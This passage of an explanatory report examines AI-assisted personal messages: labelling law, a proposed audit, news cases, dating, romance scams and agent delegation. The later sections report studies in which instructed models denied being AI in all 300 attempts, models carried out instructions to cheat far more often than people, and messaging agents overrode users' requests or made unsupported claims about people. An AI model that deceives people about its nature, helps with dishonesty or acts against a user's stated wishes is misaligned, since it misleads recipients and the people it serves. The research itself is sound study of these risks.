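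Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect, except when the AI assists with editing and doesn't substantially change the text. The European Commission treats spelling and grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation as exempt. It does not exempt summaries, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. Many requests to "make this sound better" fall between these two groups. The experiments also suggest that the boundary is hard to apply, since Abdulhai and colleagues found that an edit meant only to correct grammar could reverse a claim.

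Daniel may be unable to tell whether AI wrote a message even when the text must be marked. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, providers put an invisible watermark in text, typically a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The code exempts very short text and requires a watermark in plain text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, so most texts between friends would probably have none. Because detection is unreliable for plain text, providers may for now restrict detection to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, which would exclude a suspicious friend.

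The duty to label text visibly is narrower still. It applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission says that private correspondence and messages to a small closed group are not "published", even when people write them for work. Companies that break Article 50 can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

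All these duties concern where a text came from, not how AI changed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that other EU rules have the same gap. Developers of general-purpose models must document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for shifts in users' opinions. The strict rules for AI that influences voting apply only to systems intended for that purpose. In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), Sandra Wachter, one of the researchers, calls this a subtle form of influence that "the law has yet to catch up with".

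China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further. They require visible labels on several kinds of AI-generated content, including some text, and hidden labels in the file's data. Users who post AI-generated content on online platforms must declare it, and no one may maliciously remove labels. But the user's duty applies to publishing, a term that fits a public post better than a text to a friend. A provider may also supply text without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. So neither system clearly requires Ruth to tell Daniel that she used AI.

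### Whether private messages should carry labels

Lawmakers could require a label on every personal message that AI helped to write. The main argument is fairness to recipients and to people who write their own messages. If labels were reliable, an unlabelled apology would again be good evidence that the sender had made an effort. Senders would also lose the advantage they now get from not disclosing AI help.

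However, people judge writers more harshly when they disclose using AI, and the University of Kent studies by Claessens and colleagues found that this penalty was largest for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. A mandatory label would impose it on everyone who used AI, including people with dyslexia and those writing in a second language. A universal label might carry less stigma, since Airbnb guests did not rate hosts lower when they believed AI had written every profile. But Liu and colleagues found that readers trusted emotional emails less even when all the emails had the same AI label.

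Partial compliance with a labelling rule could also mislead recipients. Suppose AI helps with 40 of every 100 apologies. If all 40 senders add the label, recipients can be sure the other 60 wrote without AI. If only half do, 20 of the 80 unlabelled apologies still involve AI, and the missing label may make recipients trust them more than before. Honest users are then penalised for disclosing, while the others get credit for writing alone. Better enforcement would require software that inspects private messages, which many people would find worse than undisclosed AI help.

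A "Written with AI" label also doesn't tell Daniel what he most needs to know, which is whether Ruth is less sorry, less angry or less certain than the message suggests. Requiring agents to identify themselves seems justified, because otherwise he could believe that Ruth had written to him when she had not read the message. The case for a mandatory label is much weaker for messages that she reads and sends herself. It would be more useful to require developers to show how their assistants change such messages.

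### An audit of personal messages

An independent group could test this by adapting the Röttger design. It might recruit 400 people, each with a friend who agrees to take part. Each participant would write the friend a message, such as an apology, complaint, refusal or note of thanks, about something real but minor. Before writing, participants would rate how sorry, angry or grateful they are and say what they want to happen next.

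Each person would write a first draft and then revise it alone. Next, the assistant would improve the first draft, and the writer would edit the result until satisfied. Comparing the assisted version with the writer's own revision is fairer than comparing it with the first draft, because people also improve their writing when they revise without help. The unaided revision has to come first, or writers might borrow the assistant's phrases.

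The friend would receive one of the two finished versions, chosen at random, and ten strangers would rate each version. Nobody would read both, and the researchers would not mention AI until afterwards, because mentioning it makes readers suspicious. Recipients would judge the sender's warmth, sincerity, anger and confidence. They would also say what they thought the sender wanted, which would catch cases like Yang's, where an assistant changed a cancellation to a suspension.

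Two figures would summarize each impression:

$$D = \text{average of } (r_A - r_U) \qquad E = \text{average of } \big(|r_A - s| - |r_U - s|\big)$$

Here $r_A$ is a recipient's rating of the assisted version, $r_U$ is the rating of the unaided one, and $s$ is the writer's own rating. $D$ shows how far the assistant changed the impression, and $E$ shows whether the change made it less accurate. Suppose Ruth rates her anger at 60, and strangers rate it at 55 from her own message and 35 from the assisted one. Then $D$ is 35 − 55, or −20, and $E$ is 25 − 5, or +20. If the assistant had instead brought readers' ratings closer to 60, $E$ would be negative, and the assistant would have helped her be understood. Each friend sees only one version, so the friends' ratings can provide $D$ only as a difference between groups.

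With 400 writers and a standard deviation of 20 points in the differences between them, the margin of error for $D$ would be about ±2 points. That is precise enough to detect changes as large as those in confidence and extremity in the main Röttger study. The auditors should also report results separately for second-language writers and people with dyslexia, which would require recruiting more of them, because an overall average could hide that an assistant helps these groups but distorts what everyone else writes.

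Companies often change their models and hidden instructions, so a single audit would soon be out of date. With the writers' consent, the auditors could keep the first drafts, run them through the assistant again after every major update, and have new strangers rate the results. This repeat test would leave out the writers' edits to the assistant's version, but people seem to make few of them. A full audit once a year, with new pairs of friends, would show whether that was still true. Each round should include some texts from earlier rounds so the auditors can tell a change in the assistant from a change in what readers expect.

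## Reported cases and tests of deception and of agents that send messages

The volunteers in such an audit would write about minor matters to friends who had agreed to take part, and would read every message before sending it. The audit would therefore leave out apologies to judges, courtship between strangers and attempts to steal people's savings. News reports and a few unusual studies cover some of these situations. The news reports can't show how often things go wrong, because AI use that nobody notices or minds rarely makes the news, but they show how people reacted when a message could have serious consequences.

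### AI use that came to light

In February 2023, days after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students and staff about the shooting. HuffPost reports that two administrators signed the email, which urged readers to "come together as a community" and was described in small print at the bottom as a "paraphrase" from ChatGPT. A student whose sister attended Michigan State saw "a sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness. *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* (Castillo, 2023) reports that an associate dean apologized the next day and that two associate deans stepped back from their duties. The apology called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment", according to *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (Los Angeles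 Times, 2023).

These facts are well documented. The college disclosed its use of ChatGPT in the email, so this is a real example of the disclosure penalty. The disclosure was also vague, because "paraphrase" could mean that staff reworded ChatGPT's text or that ChatGPT reworded theirs.

In a less clear case from October 2025, two professors at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign contacted about 100 students who seemed to have faked their attendance in a data science course, and many apologized by email. ayjay (2025) quotes an Ars Technica report that 80% of the apologies were almost identically worded. One of the professors, Karle Flanagan, told the New York Times that she had welcomed the first few, but as more arrived with the same phrase, "suddenly it became a little less sincere" (Vigdor and Ziegler, 2025). The professors then displayed the apologies in a lecture.

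The similar wording is documented, but the professors inferred that AI had written the emails. A column in the student newspaper, The Daily Illini (2025), objected to the coverage and pointed out that writing software now offers AI suggestions whether or not the writer wants them. Some students may have accepted a suggested phrase, copied a classmate's email or written "I sincerely apologize" because it is a stock phrase. Chatbots are a plausible explanation for so many similar emails, but the similarity doesn't prove that any particular student used one. The professors noticed it only because they had dozens of apologies for the same offence to compare, whereas Daniel would have only Ruth's.

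In a 2026 New Zealand criminal case, a woman who had burned down her rented house and assaulted people who came to help her gave the court letters of apology. Questioned at her sentencing, she admitted using AI to "help" write them, according to Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*. The judge, Tom Gilbert, had asked two AI tools to draft a letter of remorse and concluded that hers were AI-generated, "albeit with tweaks around the edges". ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* takes this quotation from the hearing transcript. It is unclear how much of the letters she wrote herself.

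Her lawyer argued that some defendants can't find the right words and look for help. The prosecutor accepted that using AI didn't mean she lacked remorse. Gilbert said that he didn't think poorly of her for using it, but that a computer-generated letter didn't help him decide whether her remorse was genuine. Similarly, Khadpe and colleagues found that readers could infer almost nothing about the fictional John's warmth from his AI-labelled apology.

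The letters may have made her prison sentence longer. Gilbert started from 45 months and took off 15% for her guilty pleas, 20% for her background and mental health, and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. Her lawyer had asked for 10% for remorse, which would have reduced the sentence by about two more months. But Gilbert might have given only 5% even if she had written every word herself.

### Dating

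People who meet online may have little except each other's messages to judge by, so AI help could mislead them more than it would mislead old friends. *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that daters who use AI most often ask chatbots to draft messages to potential matches and interpret the replies. Others use it to build their profiles. In a 2025 survey by the dating company Match Group and researchers affiliated with the Kinsey Institute, 26% of US singles said they had used AI to enhance their dating lives. That figure includes uses other than messages, so the share who have sent AI-written messages is probably lower.

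The people in the Associated Press story disagreed about what is acceptable. Marie Lansley, 36, asks chatbots for help starting conversations, which she finds hard on apps but easy in person. Mason Naung, 25, could see the benefit for icebreakers but would consider AI use beyond the first exchanges a "small red flag". Clara Sullivan, 22, would not reply to someone if she knew AI was writing their messages.

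Dani Cohen, 27, said she would much rather get an AI-written farewell after a few dates than hear nothing. Her answer suggests a weakness in many of the experiments, which compare an AI-written message with the same message written by a person. If the sender would otherwise have written nothing, the recipient may be better off with an AI-written message.

Journalists use the word "chatfishing" for online conversations in which someone's use of AI misrepresents who is writing or how involved they are. The term covers both occasional help with a reply and whole conversations handed over to AI. Someone who edits a suggested reply at least knows what they have told their match. But a person who hands over the conversation may arrive at a date without knowing which stories they supposedly told or what the other person confided, and nobody knows how common this is.

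Dating apps now offer their own AI tools. Tinder's Chemistry feature suggests profiles that match a user's interests, which affects whom people meet but not what they write. Hinge offers AI-powered conversation starters and feedback on profiles. In ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026), Logan Ury, Hinge's director of relationship science, says AI should be a wingman and not a ghostwriter, because the person who turns up for a date should be the one their match has been talking to. She advises against pasting in chatbot-written messages. Erika Ettin, a dating coach, would allow AI only for proofreading.

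Ury draws roughly the same line as Naung. An opening line reveals little about its sender, so getting help with it hides little, whereas weeks of messages may be most of what a match knows about someone. A first date also provides a check, since Lansley, who is comfortable in person, would seem much the same there, but a person whose chatbot had supplied all the wit might not.

### Romance scams

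Romance scammers usually avoid that check by never meeting their victims. They build trust by text over weeks or months, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of human trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day. They mainly used it to polish drafts, translate and suggest replies, which ordinary users also ask it to do.

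Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Interviewees said that trafficked workers still cost less than AI models, and that senior staff handled the final stage, when victims lose their money. But in one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on making first contact and building trust, the stages AI could most easily take over.

The researchers then ran the week-long texting experiment mentioned earlier, in which people trusted a language model more than a human partner without knowing that one of the two was an AI. The volunteers, mostly from a university community, agreed to text each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The human partners had six hours of training and followed the same plan as the AI for building a friendship, without romance. Of the 32 volunteers who began the main study, 22 finished.

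The 22 volunteers rated the AI higher than the human partners on overall trust, emotional trust and connection, and all three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.007 for overall trust). They also rated the AI as somewhat more reliable, but that difference was not significant. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%, a difference of about six people.

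With so few participants, the size of the AI's advantage is very uncertain. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, not experienced scammers. Installing a free app is also much less risky than sending a stranger money. Still, the study shows that an AI can keep up a week of friendly conversation well enough for people to trust it, at least when they have agreed to talk to it.

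Asking the partner directly gave little protection. One volunteer asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her, and believed his denial. In a separate test, the researchers told three commercial models to pose as human, then asked each in several ways whether it was an AI. None of the 300 attempts produced an admission. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

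Automatic filters did no better when the researchers ran three of them on 250 simulated scam conversations that stopped before anyone asked for money. One filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. A scammer's kind message can be word for word the same as a friend's, so a filter would have to follow the whole relationship and notice, for example, when a new friend starts to talk about investments.

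### Who is deceiving whom

The AI in that study was following the researchers' instructions, so the experiment models a criminal who uses AI as a tool, not an assistant that manipulates people by itself. Who is misled and who could prevent it depend on where the deception comes from.

If Ruth asks a chatbot to write an apology expressing remorse she doesn't feel, she is deceiving Daniel. But he knows who she is, can compare the apology with what she does next, and can hold her to it. A romance scammer's victim can do none of this because the person they trust doesn't exist. If Ruth's assistant has a bias she doesn't notice, as in the autocomplete experiments, it may mislead both her and Daniel, and only the company that runs it may be able to find out.

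A measure against one of these problems may do nothing about the others. Criminals will ignore a rule that requires labels. An audit could show that an assistant represents its users accurately, but it would not stop a user from asking the assistant to lie. Advice to be suspicious of strangers who mention investments won't help Daniel decide whether Ruth is sorry.

### Assistants that speak for someone else

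In all the cases of exposed AI use above, a person presumably decided to send the message. An agent can also hold a conversation on someone's behalf, and companies have begun to try this with their employees. In *Delegating (or not) to machines*, published in July 2026, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues mention assistants at IBM and Accenture that handle human resources questions. They also report four preregistered studies of whether leaders would let AI talk to their staff for them.

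Many managers would let an AI handle some of their communication with their teams. In one study, 302 American managers imagined giving routine team communication to an assistant who would never make errors. They were willing to use an AI assistant 41% of the time and a human one 49% of the time. In another, 599 managers believed they were leading an online team and chose how to ask its members for feedback on six topics. They chose the AI 71% of the time for operational topics, such as deadlines, but 31% of the time for sensitive ones, such as bullying.

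They were reluctant mainly because they expected AI to show employees less care. Worries about losing control had a less consistent effect. If managers' willingness depends on how caring the AI seems, better writing could lead them to delegate more. In an experiment with 1,199 people who imagined being managers, those who saw a warm AI-written reply to an overwhelmed employee were willing to use the AI 32% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw a more distant reply. The researchers did not ask employees what they thought. In Cardon and Coman's survey, employees doubted a supervisor's sincerity when AI had written most of a message of praise, even though they found the message effective.

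Delegation may also make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed people ten rolls of a die and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Some people reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it. Two studies with about 1,400 people in total gave nearly the same results.

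| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the lie. The figure for the dial is based on a somewhat harsh standard, which counts anyone who chose a setting even one step away from full accuracy as dishonest. The dial also differs from a chatbot, which people instruct in words. When Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions for a person or a machine, about a quarter asked for some cheating in either case.

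The larger difference was in how often people and language models complied. Human helpers carried out only about 25–40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they would have earned more by obeying, while the models carried out about 60–95%, depending on the task. Ending the instructions with a ban on the specific lie reduced the models' compliance most, and general reminders about honesty were less effective. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

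Dice games involve no relationship, so the results may not carry over to friends. But they suggest two ways a personal agent could make dishonesty easier. Ruth might not want to invent a sick relative herself, but she might ask her agent to "get Daniel to forgive me for cancelling" and not look closely at the excuse it gives him. And if she did ask for a lie, the agent might be more willing than a friend to pass it on.

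Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants in economic games handed about 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other player couldn't tell. Even so, choices by players who didn't know whether they faced a person or an AI led to about the same payoffs as choices by players who knew they faced a person.

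### When both sides delegate

If Ruth's agent arranges dinner with Daniel's agent and neither person reads the exchange, the result may still be wrong even if each agent does its job well. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with simulated groups of 4, 8 or 16 people sharing a food order or booking a trip. One person in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. A single agent serving the whole group honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents for each person that could message each other.

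In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agents passed the request on to the agent that made the final decision. But the text that agent was working from included the request in only 47–67% of runs, because agents often acted before messages reached them. Even when the text included the request, the group honoured it only 56–68% of the time. In most runs, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request. Two of the models made unsupported claims about a person in more than half of their runs. One of those two models judged whether the claims were unsupported, and nobody checked its judgements against human opinion.

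Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a program that blocked the order until the agent had read its waiting messages. The request then succeeded in 73% of runs with one model and 62% with another, compared with 46% and 30% when they repeated the runs without the program. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order made almost no difference.

These results bear on what counts as telling someone something. If Ruth's agent tells Daniel's that she will be an hour late, her records show that the message arrived, but Daniel may still be waiting at the restaurant. In business, leaving a message with someone's assistant often counts as telling them. That convention would work for a change of time if Daniel had chosen to let his agent take such messages. It doesn't work for an apology, because Daniel can't forgive Ruth for something he hasn't heard about, and a summary might leave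 out the part that mattered. If Ruth's agent conveys her meaning accurately 90% of the time, and Daniel's agent summarizes the message accurately 90% of the time, he gets the right meaning only about 81% of the time.

It is also unclear when the agents have made a promise. If chatbots can't promise, as van Woudenberg and colleagues argue, an agreement between two agents binds Ruth only because she authorized it. If she told her agent to accept Daniel's invitations whenever she was free, she has in effect promised to come. If it offers to lend him £500 without her permission, she hasn't promised anything, but she would owe him at least a prompt correction, since he may already have spent money because of the offer.

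A Dutch court case shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility when a chatbot may have been involved. A couple in Zwolle married in April 2025 with a friend officiating, and in January 2026 a court annulled the marriage because they had not made the declaration that the law requires. They had argued that they meant to marry whatever the exact wording, according to Arab News' *Dutch couple’s marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026). The ruling states that ChatGPT generated the friend's speech. The couple deny this in NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), saying that the friend wrote it himself and only asked ChatGPT whether it was legally valid.

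The missing words are documented, but ChatGPT's role is disputed. The couple blame the municipality, whose registrar attended the ceremony to supervise it and had a duty to check the wording. The municipality confirmed that the registrar decided not to intervene. The couple have since had to marry again.

No registrar is involved when two friends' agents arrange a dinner. If the arrangement fails, Ruth can say that she never wrote the message and Daniel that he never saw it, and both may blame the software, as some students did when conversations failed in Hohenstein and Jung's study. A reasonable rule between friends is that each person answers for what their own agent sends, and for what it receives and fails to pass on. If Ruth's agent ignored a clear instruction, she could complain to the developer, but she would still owe Daniel an apology. They could avoid the problem by letting their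 agents suggest times and treating nothing as settled until both of them have confirmed it themselves.
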